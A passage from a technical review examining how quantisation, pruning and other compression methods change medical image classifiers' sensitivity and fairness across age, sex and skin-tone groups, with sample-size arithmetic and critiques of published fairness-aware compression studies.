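| *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, CheXpert images | 0.597 | 0.883 (ages 40–64) |
| Same study, NIH images | 0.851 | 0.938 (ages 40–64) |
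| Same study, PadChest images | 0.682 | 0.966 (ages 40–64) |

In the CLARiTy study, the AUC hardly changed after age 40 (0.795 at 60–74 and 0.798 from 75), but the researchers warn that they had too few patients to draw conclusions about groups. The gaps in the other study are much larger and harder to trust. On the NIH images, the under-40s had a sensitivity of 0.805 and a specificity of 0.209. For a single finding, those values limit the AUC to at most 0.846, but the table reports a higher one, so it either averages over several findings or contains an error. A shortage of young patients doesn't fully explain the gaps either, because the gap was about 0.28 in both CheXpert, where under-40s made up 19% of the dataset, and PadChest, where they made up 6%.

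Classifiers can perform worse on older patients. *Artificial Intelligence Software for Diabetic Eye Screening* reports sensitivities averaging over 90% in most age groups but 82.5% in people aged 65 and over, all at the same threshold. Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues (2026) found in *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification* that skin-lesion classifiers also perform best on the youngest patients. For two recent sets of eye models, *GlaucomaMarker* (2026) and *OphMAE* (2026), performance differed more by age than by sex or race. The clinic has to test every age band because it can't know in advance which one will have the worst results.

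### How many patients each group needs

Suppose one in ten diseased patients flips after compression and sensitivity falls by 5 points, so that 7.5% are lost and 2.5% gained. To have an 80% chance of detecting this fall with McNemar's test, a group needs about

N = (1.96√f + 0.84√(f − d²))² / d²

diseased patients, where f is the share who flip and d is the net fall. With f = 0.10 and d = 0.05, N is about 310. At a prevalence of 0.8%, finding 310 cases takes nearly 39,000 screened people, and that is for one group. A 3-point fall with the same flip rate takes about 870 cases.

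Very few collections are large enough to check many patient groups. *Subgroup Performance of a Commercial Digital Breast Tomosynthesis Model* (2025) describes a test on 163,449 screening examinations, with 1,368 cancers. If those cancers were spread evenly, they would fill four age bands of 310, with 128 left over, but in practice the bands would not be equal.

Even a small patient group can show a large drop in sensitivity. In a group with 30 cancers, each cancer whose result changes after compression moves sensitivity by 3.3 points. If the compressed model misses three cancers that the original detected and detects none that the original missed, sensitivity falls by 10 points, though the true fall could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 21 points. The clinic should publish these counts and the range.

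Specificity is much easier to measure because there are many more healthy people to test. In a group of 5,000 healthy people, if compression flips 3% of the results and as many become correct as become wrong, the margin of error for the change in specificity is only about half a percentage point in either direction.

A shift in the scores is even easier to detect. Suppose that, among 10,000 women under 50, the original model's probabilities add up to 33 and the compressed model's to 21. The compressed model then predicts 36% fewer cancers in the same women. The clinic can see this without any diagnoses, although it needs them to find out which total is closer to the truth. Ideally, it compares both totals with the number of cancers in each group, and the scores near the threshold with the disease rate among patients with those scores.

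### Ranges, repeated tests and merged groups

A bootstrap gives a range for almost any measure. The analyst draws patients at random from the test set, putting each one back before the next draw, until the sample is as large as the test set. Some patients appear more than once and others not at all. Repeating this 1,000 times and recalculating the change each time produces 1,000 values, and the middle 95% of them form the range. All of a patient's images must be kept together in each sample, along with the scores from both the original and compressed models.

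Lotfinia and colleagues tested how much it matters to count patients rather than images. They shuffled the race labels among patients, so that any difference between the groups was due to chance. Tests that treated every image as a separate patient still found a "significant" difference in the false-alarm rate 52% of the time, compared with the expected 5% for tests that used whole patients as the unit.

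The largest gap between any two groups can mislead because it can't be negative, so chance differences push it above zero even if compression harmed no group. Suppose there are four groups of 100 diseased patients, and compression changes the classifier's result for a tenth of each group, with changes equally likely in either direction. The best and worst changes in sensitivity will then differ by about 6.5 percentage points on average. In one of the two hospitals that Lotfinia and colleagues studied, the median gap in AUC between race groups was 0.060, while chance alone would have produced about 0.046.

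Testing many groups can produce false alarms, just as testing many findings can. Four age bands, two sexes, four density categories and three scanners make 13 groups, so three measures per group require 39 tests. With that many independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 86%. Holm's method, which Jaheen used, limits this chance to 5%. The analyst sorts the p-values, compares the smallest with 0.05/39, the next with 0.05/38 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. Lotfinia and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which is less strict and limits the expected share of false alarms among the results it flags.

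Either correction makes real harm harder to detect. At the strictest of Holm's limits, detecting the 5-point fall would take about 660 diseased patients per group instead of 310. With only four planned tests, it would take about 440. This is a good reason to name a few main groups and check the rest only for warning signs, which the clinic can follow up with more cases.

The analyst needs no correction for multiple tests if the clinic requires the model to meet a non-inferiority margin in every group, because a harmful model would then have to pass every test to be accepted. But a harmless model may fail by chance. If it has an 80% chance of passing in each of four independent groups, it passes all four only 41% of the time.

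Merging groups provides more cases but can hide a loss in one of them, so the clinic should set the rule for merging in advance, such as merging neighbouring age bands until each has 100 cancers. Merging hospitals can also distort comparisons between groups. Lotfinia and colleagues found a significant race gap in AUC in 40 of 117 models when they pooled patients from both hospitals, but in none within either hospital. The hospitals had different mixes of patients, so part of the apparent race gap may have been a difference between hospitals. It is safer to calculate each group's change within each hospital and then average the changes.

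### What a shared threshold does

Two patient groups can have the same AUC but very different sensitivities at the same threshold. This happens when the classifier gives higher scores overall to both the sick and healthy patients in one group. It then detects a larger share of that group's cases but also flags a larger share of its healthy patients.

Lotfinia and colleagues found this pattern in most of their chest X-ray models. They built the models from nine public image networks and gave each model one threshold, chosen for a sensitivity of 80%. In the hospital that supplied the MIMIC-CXR images, the false-alarm rate differed significantly between race groups in 107 of 117 models. The median gap between the groups with the highest and lowest rates was 12 false alarms per 100 X-rays without the finding. In the hospital that supplied CheXpert, the rate differed significantly in 54 models,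 and the median gap was 6 per 100. AUC did not differ significantly between race groups for any model in either hospital.

The models could raise fewer false alarms for a group and still miss more of its disease cases. Among patients under 40 at the MIMIC-CXR hospital, the false-alarm rate was typically 13% for Hispanic patients and 28% for White patients, but the models found the disease in only 50% of positive X-rays from Hispanic patients, compared with 70% for White patients. Training the image networks on equal numbers of X-rays from each race did not remove the differences.

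At the MIMIC-CXR hospital, an AUC gap between races had to reach about 0.08 to count as significant, so the study could have missed smaller real gaps. Thresholds explain only part of the age gap, because within hospitals the AUC differed significantly between age bands in 64 of the 117 models. Still, a model can have similar AUCs across age groups and perform differently at a single threshold. In *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (2026), a classifier for enlarged hearts had an AUC of 0.912 for patients up to age 40 and 0.907 for older patients, but at a threshold of 0.5 it was more sensitive and less accurate in the younger group.

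When patient groups share a threshold, the same change in everyone's scores can also widen the gap in sensitivity between groups. Suppose the logits of diseased patients are normally distributed with the same standard deviation in two groups, and the threshold lies 1.5 standard deviations below the mean in group A and 0.8 below it in group B. If compression lowers every logit by 0.2 standard deviations, sensitivity falls by about 3 percentage points in group A and 6 in group B.

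| | Sensitivity, original | Sensitivity, compressed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 93.3% | 90.3% | −3.0 points |
| Group B | 78.8% | 72.6% | −6.2 points |

Group B loses twice as much because more of its patients have scores near the threshold. Lowering the threshold by the same 0.2 for everyone undoes the loss in both groups. To check whether this is the cause, the clinic can colour the points by group in the plot of compressed against original logits. If the groups follow the same line, one new threshold is enough.

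Pham and colleagues showed how strongly the choice of threshold affects which patients are missed. They used one uncompressed chest X-ray model and changed only its thresholds. They first set each finding's threshold to give the best F1. For the rare findings, they then switched to thresholds that maximised sensitivity in the worst-off group, provided at least 5% of the flagged images had the finding. Each finding still had one threshold for all patients.

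| VinDr-CXR, five rare findings | Best-F1 thresholds | New thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cases missed | 47% | 27% |
| Share missed, worst age group | 63% | 13% |
| Share missed, worst sex group | 51% | 16% |
| Rare findings flagged per 100 X-rays | 4.9 | 38.9 |

The gains are real, but their size is uncertain because the test set had only 56 cases, with 3 to 19 for each finding. With the new thresholds, the worst age group seems to have had better results than patients overall, which is impossible if the groups cover everyone. The likely reason is that most images had no recorded age, so the age groups left out many of the cases. The new thresholds also gave radiologists almost eight times as many flags to check. Requiring 10% of flags to be correct, instead of 5%, kept the share of cases missed at 31% and cut the flags to 18.2 per 100 X-rays. On MIMIC-CXR, with 78,946 test images,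 the model still missed 74% of rare cases with the new thresholds, down from 87%.

### Should each group have its own threshold?

Separate thresholds appeal to clinics because they need no retraining and almost no memory. If groups' scores differ only by a shift, suitable thresholds can give the groups the same sensitivity and specificity. Lotfinia and colleagues recommend examining the thresholds before retraining a model, and cite earlier work in which separate thresholds for front and back views of the chest narrowed a racial gap in missed disease. They did not test group-specific thresholds themselves.

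Setting a separate threshold for each age group can't fix worse ranking either. In the CLARiTy study, the AUC was 0.749 for patients under 40 and 0.805 for those aged 40–59. If scores follow bell curves with equal spread, a model with 80% sensitivity in both groups would raise false alarms for about 46% of healthy patients under 40 and 35% of healthy patients aged 40–59. More of the younger patients would then get unnecessary follow-up.

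Equal sensitivity may also be the wrong aim when the disease is rarer in one group. If the scores are well calibrated, a clinic using a single threshold of 1% refers everyone whose risk is at least 1%, whatever their age. Raising the sensitivity for women in their forties to the level of women in their seventies could mean referring a 45-year-old with a risk of 0.5% while sending home a 72-year-old with a risk of 0.8%. When prevalence differs, a clinic usually can't both treat equal risks equally and miss the same share of cases in each group, and people disagree about which is fair.

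Setting a separate threshold for each group also has practical problems. Each group needs enough cases of its own. In the earlier example, the safe threshold chosen from 80 cases caused about twice as many false alarms as an exact one. The software also has to know the patient's group, which many records don't include. With age bands, a woman's result could change on her fiftieth birthday even though her image and score stay the same. Thresholds based on race or sex may be unlawful in some countries. Age is less contentious because screening programmes already use it to decide whom to invite, and separate thresholds for different scanners should be even easier to justify.

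For a compressed model, the clinic can aim just to keep the gap between groups roughly as it was in the original model, and deal with that gap separately. It can first set one new threshold for everyone. If one group's scores have clearly shifted by a different amount, it can set that group's threshold so that the compressed model refers the same share of the group as the original did, as it would for a whole programme.

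### Tests of compressed models by age

No published study seems to report how quantisation changes a screening classifier's results by age band on mammograms, retinal images or chest X-rays. The closest study of medical images, *FairQuant* (2026), groups patients by skin tone and sex. Hooker and colleagues compared age groups, but they used photographs of celebrities and published error rates only for pruned models. *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026), a paper on speech, describes the effect of compression on bias as an open question whose answer varies with the method, the field and the characteristic studied.

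The bachelor's thesis *Embedded Trustworthy AI for Healthcare* (Tompea, 2026, Delft University of Technology) does split its results by age, though it uses tables of health records rather than images. Tompea trained a tiny network, with 221 parameters, to predict diabetes from eight measurements, such as blood glucose. The data came from 768 women of Pima heritage, split at their median age of about 29. A larger network, with about 155,000 parameters, predicted early readmission from 101,766 hospital records, split at age 65. Tompea converted both networks to INT8 and measured the difference in sensitivity between the younger and older groups.

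| Network | Sensitivity gap, FP32 | Sensitivity gap, INT8 | Accuracy, FP32 → INT8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes, ordinary training data | 0.177 | 0.162 | 75.4% → 73.2% |
| Diabetes, heavy noise in the training data | 0.221 | 0.369 | 74.9% → 71.9% |
| Hospital readmission | 0.041 | 0.016 | 88.2% → 88.2% |

(Tompea added the noise as a rough stand-in for privacy protection.)

The direction of the change was therefore inconsistent, and the numbers are too small to support much. Each diabetes test used about 77 women, about 27 of whom had diabetes, so one changed prediction for a woman with diabetes could move her age group's sensitivity by several points. Tompea suggests that the larger network has a smoother boundary between its two answers, which rounding disturbs less. A simpler explanation is that the larger network flagged almost nobody, which would put sensitivity close to zero in both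 groups and keep the gap between them small. Only about 11% of the records in this collection are early readmissions, so a program that never predicted one would be right about 89% of the time, slightly more often than the network was.

Tompea also varied the shared threshold for the diabetes models and averaged the results over two kinds of model and all noise levels. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.6 widened the sensitivity gap from 0.152 to 0.208, while raising it to 0.7 narrowed the gap to 0.124 and lowered accuracy by 1.1 points. Tompea presents 0.7 as the best setting for fairness. However, raising the threshold cannot increase sensitivity, and the thesis does not report how many more women with diabetes the models missed in either group.

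## Compression methods designed to protect patient groups

A manufacturer that finds compression has worsened results for one patient group can also change how it compresses the classifier. Several research teams have built methods that use patients' group labels to decide which weights to delete or round. Some are designed to keep compression from harming any group. Others are meant to narrow a gap between groups that the original model already had, and they shrink the model only as a side effect or not at all.

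Nearly all the tests used two public collections of skin images. Fitzpatrick-17k has 16,577 photographs of 114 skin conditions, with labels for skin type from 1 (lightest) to 6 (darkest). Most studies combine types 1 to 3 as light skin and types 4 to 6 as dark. ISIC 2019 has 25,331 close-up images taken with a dermatoscope, a type of skin magnifier, in eight or nine diagnostic categories, and records the patient's age and sex. Neither collection resembles a screening population, because someone had already judged each patch of skin worth photographing. The networks also choose between diagnoses and have no referral threshold.

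### Deleting weights that mainly help one group

Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2022), in *FairPrune*, proposed deleting weights that matter a lot to the group with better results but little to the other group. They measure the importance of a weight w with the curvature term from the excess-loss formula:

importance to a group = ½ × curvature of that group's loss × w²

score = importance to the worse-served group − β × importance to the better-served group

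The software deletes the weights with the lowest scores. The number β sets how much the better-served group may lose. Here are two invented weights, with β = 1/3:

| Weight | Curvature, worse-served group | Curvature, better-served group | Importance to worse-served group | Importance to better-served group | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 0.2 | 5 | 50 | 0.10 | 1.00 | −0.23 |
| B: 0.1 | 10 | 10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

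Ordinary pruning by importance would delete parameter B, because it has little effect on the results for either group. FairPrune deletes A instead, which worsens the model's performance on both groups more than deleting B would but narrows the gap between them.

The same thing happened in the experiments. Wu and colleagues used a VGG-11 network to compare FairPrune with ordinary pruning that calculates importance from all the images together. Both methods deleted 35% of the weights on Fitzpatrick-17k and 50% on ISIC 2019. The table shows sensitivity averaged over the diagnoses.

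| Images | Model | Better-served group | Worse-served group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitzpatrick-17k (dark, light skin) | Original | 58.1% | 49.5% | 8.6 points |
| | Ordinary pruning | 57.0% | 49.4% | 7.6 |
| | FairPrune | 51.9% | 47.7% | 4.2 |
| ISIC 2019 (women, men) | Original | 73.3% | 68.4% | 4.9 |
| | Ordinary pruning | 73.4% | 67.8% | 5.6 |
| | FairPrune | 67.4% | 67.5% | 0.1 |

(On Fitzpatrick-17k the original network did better on dark skin, so light skin was the worse-served group.)

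FairPrune almost closed the gap in sensitivity between women and men, but only by missing more of the women's conditions, not by finding more of the men's. Ordinary pruning changed sensitivity by at most about one point in any group. In both experiments, it was the better choice for someone who only wants a smaller model that harms nobody.

The formula is also weak because it leaves out the slope of the loss, assuming that training has already brought it to zero. Training does that for all the images together, but the slope for each group can still be steep, as the example with 900 and 100 images showed. The omitted term may be largest for the small group that the method is supposed to protect.

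### Rounding to powers of two

*FairQuantize* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2024) rounds weights instead of deleting them, which changes them less. It rounds each chosen weight to the nearest power of two on a logarithmic scale, so 0.50 stays the same, 0.031 becomes 0.03125 and −0.20 becomes −0.25. Its score has the same form as FairPrune's, but uses the size of the rounding error instead of the size of the weight. The method rounds a few weights at a time, fixes them, and retrains the rest before rounding more.

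On Fitzpatrick-17k, the version with 20% of the weights rounded again narrowed the gap by lowering sensitivity for the better-served group, from 58.1% to 53.7% for dark skin. Sensitivity for light skin barely changed, from 49.5% to 49.3%. On ISIC 2019, with 80% of the weights rounded, sensitivity rose from 72.1% to 83.5% in women and from 72.5% to 84.9% in men.

Rounding weights can hardly raise sensitivity by 11 or 12 points, so most of that gain must come from the retraining. A peer reviewer of *FairQuantize* called a gain of about ten points unusual for quantisation and asked for a note that the comparison figures came from earlier papers. The authors replied that Fitzpatrick-17k, where the gain was smaller, is a harder collection with more classes. The paper does not compare its method with ordinary rounding followed by the same retraining, so the results don't show what the group scores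 contributed.

Another reviewer asked why the paper gave a sensitivity gap of 0.361 for the original network when the two groups' average sensitivities differed by only 0.086. The larger figure is the average absolute difference between the groups across all 114 diagnoses. Differences in opposite directions therefore don't cancel, and chance differences also increase the average. A test set of 20% of the collection has about 29 images per diagnosis. If 10 of those show dark skin and 19 show light skin, a network that is right half the time in both groups would still have an average gap of about 0.16 by chance.

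That makes small improvements in this measure hard to trust, and a later test supports the doubt. *FairLRF* (Guo, Xia and Shi, 2025), which shares two authors with FairQuantize, trained a new VGG-11 on Fitzpatrick-17k and applied the older methods to it. FairQuantize lowered the gap from 0.281 to 0.268, a 5% cut, compared with 25% in the original paper. FairPrune lowered it to 0.256, as did an ordinary compression method that used no group labels.

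### Giving more bits to the filters that a group needs

*FairQuant* (2026) identifies the parts of the network that matter to at least one patient group and keeps them at higher precision, so it doesn't need to sacrifice one group's performance for another's.

First, the software runs 50 batches of 128 training images through the original network without changing it. For each group separately, it calculates the slope of the loss for every weight and estimates the weight's importance as

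importance = sum over the batches of (slope × weight)²

A weight's importance to a group is the slope of the group's loss with respect to that weight, times the weight. This is roughly how much the group's loss would change if the weight became zero. The method rounds weights rather than deleting them, so this is only an approximate guide to the damage. The software averages the importance over each filter and divides by the group's total, so that every group's values add up to the same amount. It then gives each filter the highest of its group values.

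Taking the highest value matters when one group is small. Suppose a network has three filters and 90% of patients belong to the large group.

| Filter | Importance to the large group | Importance to the small group | Average over patients | Highest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.073 | 0.08 |
| B | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.024 | 0.06 |
| C | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.030 | 0.03 |

Averaging over patients ranks B last, so B would get the fewest bits, even though the small group depends on it most. Ranking by the highest value puts C last instead.

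Next, the method divides a fixed budget of bits among the filters. In the main experiments, the least important 20% of filters got 2 bits per weight, the next 40% got 4 and the top 40% got 8. The average across filters is 5.2 bits, but because filters contain different numbers of weights, the networks ended up with between 3.8 and 5.0 bits per weight. The networks then went through 10 more epochs (passes through the training images) of quantisation-aware training. The loss included a penalty of half the difference between the highest and lowest group losses in each batch.

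A second version of *FairQuant* learns the number of bits during this training. Each filter has an extra trainable number x, and

bits = 4 + (8 − 4) × tanh(|x|), rounded to a whole number

A filter with an x of 0 gets 4 bits, 0.55 gives 6 and 2 gives 8. A small penalty on x² pushes every filter towards 4 bits, so a filter keeps more than 4 only if the extra bits lower the loss enough to offset the penalty.

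### Ordinary 8-bit and 4-bit versions

*FairQuant* includes plain post-training quantisation at 8 and 4 bits, which can be compared with the versions designed to protect patient groups. It is one of the few sources on how ordinary rounding affects these groups in medical images. Each cell gives average accuracy, accuracy in the worst group, and the gap between the best and worst groups in percentage points.

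| Images and groups | Network | Original | Plain 8-bit | Plain 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitzpatrick-17k, skin tone | DeiT-Tiny | 53.0 / 47.0 / 12.1 | 53.0 / 47.0 / 12.0 | 45.5 / 40.2 / 10.6 |
| | TinyViT | 56.3 / 50.0 / 12.6 | 55.5 / 49.5 / 12.0 | 3.0 / 2.0 / 1.9 |
| | ResNet-18 | 50.6 / 44.1 / 12.9 | 50.5 / 44.0 / 13.0 | 23.4 / 19.0 / 8.9 |
| ISIC 2019, sex | DeiT-Tiny | 81.3 / 81.0 / 0.8 | 81.3 / 81.0 / 0.7 | 81.4 / 79.1 / 5.7 |
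| | TinyViT | 84.8 / 82.9 / 4.4 | 84.6 / 82.5 / 4.8 | 53.3 / 47.6 / 9.1 |
| | ResNet-50 | 76.8 / 75.8 / 2.7 | 76.4 / 75.9 / 1.3 | 57.8 / 51.9 / 13.9 |

At 8 bits, accuracy in the worst group stayed within half a point of the original in all six cases. At 4 bits, the outcome depended on the network and the dataset. DeiT-Tiny lost nothing on average on ISIC 2019, but TinyViT became useless on Fitzpatrick-17k.

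The DeiT-Tiny result on ISIC 2019 is the one where average accuracy would hide the harm to the worst group. Average accuracy went from 81.3% to 81.4%, so a manufacturer that looked only at the average would release the 4-bit version. But accuracy in the worst group fell from 81.0% to 79.1%, and the gap between the worst and best groups grew from 0.8 to 5.7 points, so accuracy in the best group must have risen by about three points.

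The study classifies patients' sex as female, male or unknown, but does not report which group had the worst results. If it was the unknown group and that group is small, a few images could account for much of the change.

A gap between patient groups can shrink because results get worse for everyone. In an extreme case, TinyViT's gap on Fitzpatrick-17k shrank from 12.6 points to 1.9 when its accuracy fell to 3%. Another common measure, equalised odds, also improved, from 0.227 to 0.015. It combines the groups' differences in sensitivity and false alarm rate.

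### How much of the recovery came from training

The versions that used group data did much better than plain 4-bit rounding. The table shows accuracy in the worst group.

| Images | Network | Original | Plain 8-bit | Plain 4-bit | Fixed bit pattern, trained | Learned bits, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitzpatrick-17k | DeiT-Tiny | 47.0% | 47.0% | 40.2% | 47.9% | 46.0% |
| | TinyViT | 50.0% | 49.5% | 2.0% | 44.5% | 48.2% |
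| | ResNet-18 | 44.1% | 44.0% | 19.0% | 36.1% | 41.5% |
| ISIC 2019 | DeiT-Tiny | 81.0% | 81.0% | 79.1% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| | TinyViT | 82.9% | 82.5% | 47.6% | 82.5% | 81.1% |
| | ResNet-50 | 75.8% | 75.9% | 51.9% | 82.7% | 80.8% |

All 12 trained versions beat plain 4-bit rounding, but only four beat plain 8-bit rounding, which needs no group labels or training. If a device can store an 8-bit model, plain 8-bit rounding is easier and usually at least as good for the worst group.

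The comparison with plain 4-bit rounding is also uneven, because only the trained versions had the 10 extra epochs. ResNet-50's average accuracy on ISIC 2019 rose from 76.8% with 32-bit weights to 84.9% after compression and training. Using fewer bits can't explain that gain, which *FairQuant* attributes to the additional training. A fairer test would give the same training to the original and to an ordinary 4-bit version.

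The learned version gives another reason to suspect that most of the improvement came from training. On Fitzpatrick-17k, TinyViT's weights had 4.12 bits on average, and no weight could have fewer than 4. At least 88% of the weights therefore had exactly 4 bits, as in the plain version, yet average accuracy was 53.6%, compared with 3.0% for the plain version. The few filters with extra bits may have helped, since networks often have a small number of very sensitive layers, but the experiment can't separate their effect from that of training.

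Three further limits matter to a clinic. The study reports accuracy, not sensitivity, and benign moles are by far the largest category in ISIC 2019, so extra missed melanomas in one group might barely change the accuracy. The researchers rounded only the weights, so the results don't include any harm from clipping. Many chips have no instructions for 5-, 6- or 7-bit numbers, so a device may store these weights in 8 bits and save less memory.

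### Does quantisation-aware training widen the gaps?

The good results of trained versions seem to contradict Liu and colleagues' experiments with face images, which found that quantisation-aware training almost always left a wider gap between groups than rounding a finished model did.

Differences in training help reconcile the two findings. Liu and colleagues used ordinary quantisation-aware training, which lowers only the average loss. *FairQuant* added a penalty for differences between the groups and used group data to choose the number of bits. It did not test ordinary quantisation-aware training at a uniform 4 bits, so its results do not show whether such training helps or harms small groups in skin images. The groups also differed, because in most of the face experiments they were the classes the network had to predict.

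The training in FairQuant also did not always narrow the gap. With the fixed bit pattern, the gap was smaller than the original's for TinyViT on both collections and for ResNet-18, but larger for DeiT-Tiny on both. In two of the three cases where the gap was smaller, average accuracy also fell, by 7 and 10 points. *FairQuant* also includes an older method for pruning face classifiers, adapted to choose bits. On ISIC 2019, it gave ResNet-50 the highest average accuracy in the table (86.2%), but the gap was 10.5 points, up from 2.7 in the original. That network must also have had extra training, and the groups that were already ahead gained most of the extra accuracy.

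A network can also lower the penalty by doing worse on the best group, which reduces the difference between group losses. When the researchers increased the penalty's weight, equalised odds generally improved, but average accuracy and accuracy in the worst group fell noticeably at the highest settings. They suggest that part of the apparent gain came from errors rising in every group.

On the evidence so far, ordinary quantisation-aware training may widen gaps between patient groups and a group penalty may counteract this, but nobody seems to have tested the two against each other on medical images. A manufacturer could do so with little effort by training two 4-bit versions for the same number of epochs, one with the penalty and one without, and comparing each group's sensitivity.

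### Removing channels that separate groups, and a result by age

Another family of methods removes whole channels (the outputs of single filters) whose signals differ between patient groups. In *Achieving Fairness Through Channel Pruning for Dermatological Disease Diagnosis*, Kong, Chiu and colleagues (2024) measure how close a channel's signal for each image is to its signals for the other images, and what share of that closeness comes from patients in the same group. The channel's score is the average of −ln(share) over the images. A share of 90% gives 0.11 and a share of 50% gives 0.69, so a low score means the channel separates patient groups, such as those with light and dark skin. The method removes the lowest-scoring 2% of channels from the last convolutional layer, retrains the network, and repeats this up to three times.

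When Kong and colleagues applied the method to a FairPrune network on Fitzpatrick-17k, sensitivity was 50.4% for light skin and 57.6% for dark skin, compared with 49.5% and 58.1% in the uncompressed original. This is a better outcome than FairPrune's because sensitivity rose slightly for light skin, the worse-served group. On ISIC 2019, however, sensitivity fell by 2.0 points in women and 1.3 points in men.

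Paxton, Aslansefat and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Fairness in Skin Lesion Classification for Medical Diagnosis Using Prune Learning*, repeated the channel method on ISIC 2019, with light and dark skin as the groups, and compared it with their own method, SkewPrune, which needs no group labels. SkewPrune removes channels that respond moderately to almost the whole image, because they are probably responding to the surrounding skin. It keeps channels that respond strongly to a small part of the image, which is probably the lesion. It tells the two apart by the skewness of their signals, a measure of how lopsided the distribution is.

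| VGG-11 on ISIC 2019 | Accuracy | Average sensitivity gap | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 78% | 6.7 points | 128.8 million |
| Kong and colleagues' method, three rounds | 80% | 6.9 | 128.8 million |
| Same method, 229 channels switched off | 76% | 5.3 | 128.8 million |
| Same method, 229 channels removed | 79% | 9.4 | 128.8 million |
| SkewPrune, 229 channels removed | 79% | 5.1 | 107.9 million |

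SkewPrune is the only one of these methods that made the network smaller, by 16%, but its effect on fairness is less certain. Switching a channel off and removing it should affect the network's answers equally, yet the gap was 5.3 points in one case and 9.4 in the other, probably because retraining gives a different network each time. If so, chance alone can move the gap by four points, and SkewPrune's improvement of 1.6 points could easily be noise. Paxton and colleagues don't report repeated runs or the sensitivity for each group.

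Wei and Chakraborti (2025), in *Achieving Fair Skin Lesion Detection through Skin Tone Normalization and Channel Pruning*, extended the channel method to several patient attributes at once. Their study is one of the few to report results by age for a pruned medical image classifier. They scored each channel separately for skin tone, age and sex, then combined the three scores in a weighted sum. The weights were learned on a held-out tenth of the training images to bring the groups' average losses closer together. The network was ResNet-50, trained on ISIC 2019. They also tested recolouring the skin around the lesion to make the training images more varied.

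Pruning alone lowered the equalised odds difference between age groups from 0.68 to 0.47 and raised accuracy from 72.7% to 73.4%. Recolouring alone raised accuracy to 79.3% but left the equalised odds difference at 0.67. Using both gave an accuracy of 80.7% and a difference of 0.47. Accuracy was then about 90% for patients aged 30 to 60 but clearly lower for those under 30. Wei and Chakraborti think this may be because the training images included too few young patients.

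The paper's numbers are inconsistent, which weakens what would otherwise be an encouraging result for a clinic that worries about younger patients. The equalised odds difference here is the average of the gap in sensitivity and the gap in false alarm rate, so a value of 0.68 means that the two gaps average 68 percentage points, which is hard to believe of a network with 73% accuracy. For the finished model, one table gives a difference between the sexes of 0.48 and an accuracy of 80.7%, while another gives 0.02 and 75%. That second table has no figure for age.

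Even if the age result is right, the study doesn't show that pruning caused it, because it didn't compare the method with removing channels at random or with retraining alone. The paper also gives no accuracy by age for the original network, so it is unclear whether the under-30s gained anything. The method removes at most about 6% of the channels in one layer, which makes ResNet-50 smaller by well under 1%.

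### Chest X-rays

The pruning study closest to a screening decision is *Debiasing Deep Chest X-Ray Classifiers using Intra- and Post-processing Methods* (2022). Marcinkevičs, Ozkan and Vogt trained networks on MIMIC-CXR to give a yes-or-no answer for one finding at a time, using a threshold, and compared sensitivity between two groups.

One pruning method calculates how strongly the signal of each unit in the network affects the difference between the two groups' average scores among patients with the disease. It switches off the most influential units, resets the threshold, and repeats the process. Among the resulting networks whose balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) stays above a set minimum, it keeps the one with the smallest sensitivity gap. The method requires patients' group labels only during this procedure. The figures are averages over 20 random splits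 of the data.

| Finding and groups | Network | Sensitivity gap, before → after | Balanced accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged cardiomediastinum (the area around the heart), women and men | VGG-16 | 5 → 0 points | 77% → 76% |
| | ResNet-18 | 5 → 1 | 76% → 74% |
| Pneumonia, Hispanic and White patients | VGG-16 | 14 → 9 | 73% → 71% |
| | ResNet-18 | 14 → 11 | 73% → 70% |

The small gap between the sexes nearly disappeared, but most of the larger gap between ethnic groups remained. Marcinkevičs and colleagues suggest several reasons, including that only about 1,000 images were available for the pneumonia pruning and that ethnicity may be harder for networks to detect in an X-ray than sex. Adjusting the network's outputs separately for each group closed the ethnic gap, with a balanced accuracy of 70%, but this method requires every patient's ethnicity as an input.

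The method's success in closing the gap between the sexes is also less impressive because a cruder approach closed it in ResNet-18 too. That approach added random noise to the weights several times and kept the best result, which had a balanced accuracy of 73%. The paper doesn't give each group's sensitivity, so the gap may have closed because the model missed more cases in the group it had served better. The paper also doesn't compare the method with ordinary pruning, and switching units off with a mask doesn't shrink the model file.

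### Splitting a layer, and searching through many versions

Factorisation does shrink the file. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has a square table of 16.8 million weights. FairLRF, by Guo and colleagues, replaces this table with the product of two narrow ones, each 4,096 by 64, which together hold about half a million numbers. Ordinary factorisation keeps the 64 patterns that contribute most to the original table. FairLRF then sets some of the remaining numbers to zero, choosing them with the same kind of group score as FairPrune.

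This study has the fairest comparison with ordinary compression, because all the factorised versions were nearly the same size and none was retrained. On Fitzpatrick-17k, the average sensitivity gap was 0.281 for the original, 0.264 after ordinary factorisation and 0.210 with FairLRF. The whole network became 1.57 times smaller. Precision (the share of images given a diagnosis that really have it) rose from 50.3% to 59.9% for light skin and fell from 57.1% to 53.9% for dark skin, so it went from being higher for dark skin to being higher for light skin. On photographs of faces, the gap shrank only slightly, from 0.034 to 0.031.

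A manufacturer will probably try several compression methods and settings and keep the best version. Guo and Shi (2026), in *FairCompressAgent*, did this with a language model that picks which version to test next. They prepared 40 compressed versions of one VGG-11 network for Fitzpatrick-17k, using pruning, power-of-two rounding, factorisation and combinations of these, all with group scores and two epochs of retraining. They counted a version as acceptable if it lost no more than one point of average precision and its sensitivity gap was no wider than the original network's.

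| Method | Acceptable versions |
|---|---|
| Pruning | 0 of 8 |
| Rounding | 0 of 8 |
| Factorisation | 5 of 8 |
| Pruning, then rounding | 3 of 8 |
| Factorisation, then rounding | 2 of 8 |

Thirty of the 40 versions failed, although all of them came from methods designed to protect the worse-served group. None passed under a stricter gap limit of 0.20 instead of the original's 0.225. Pruning and rounding also saved no space, because the software still stored every weight as a 32-bit number.

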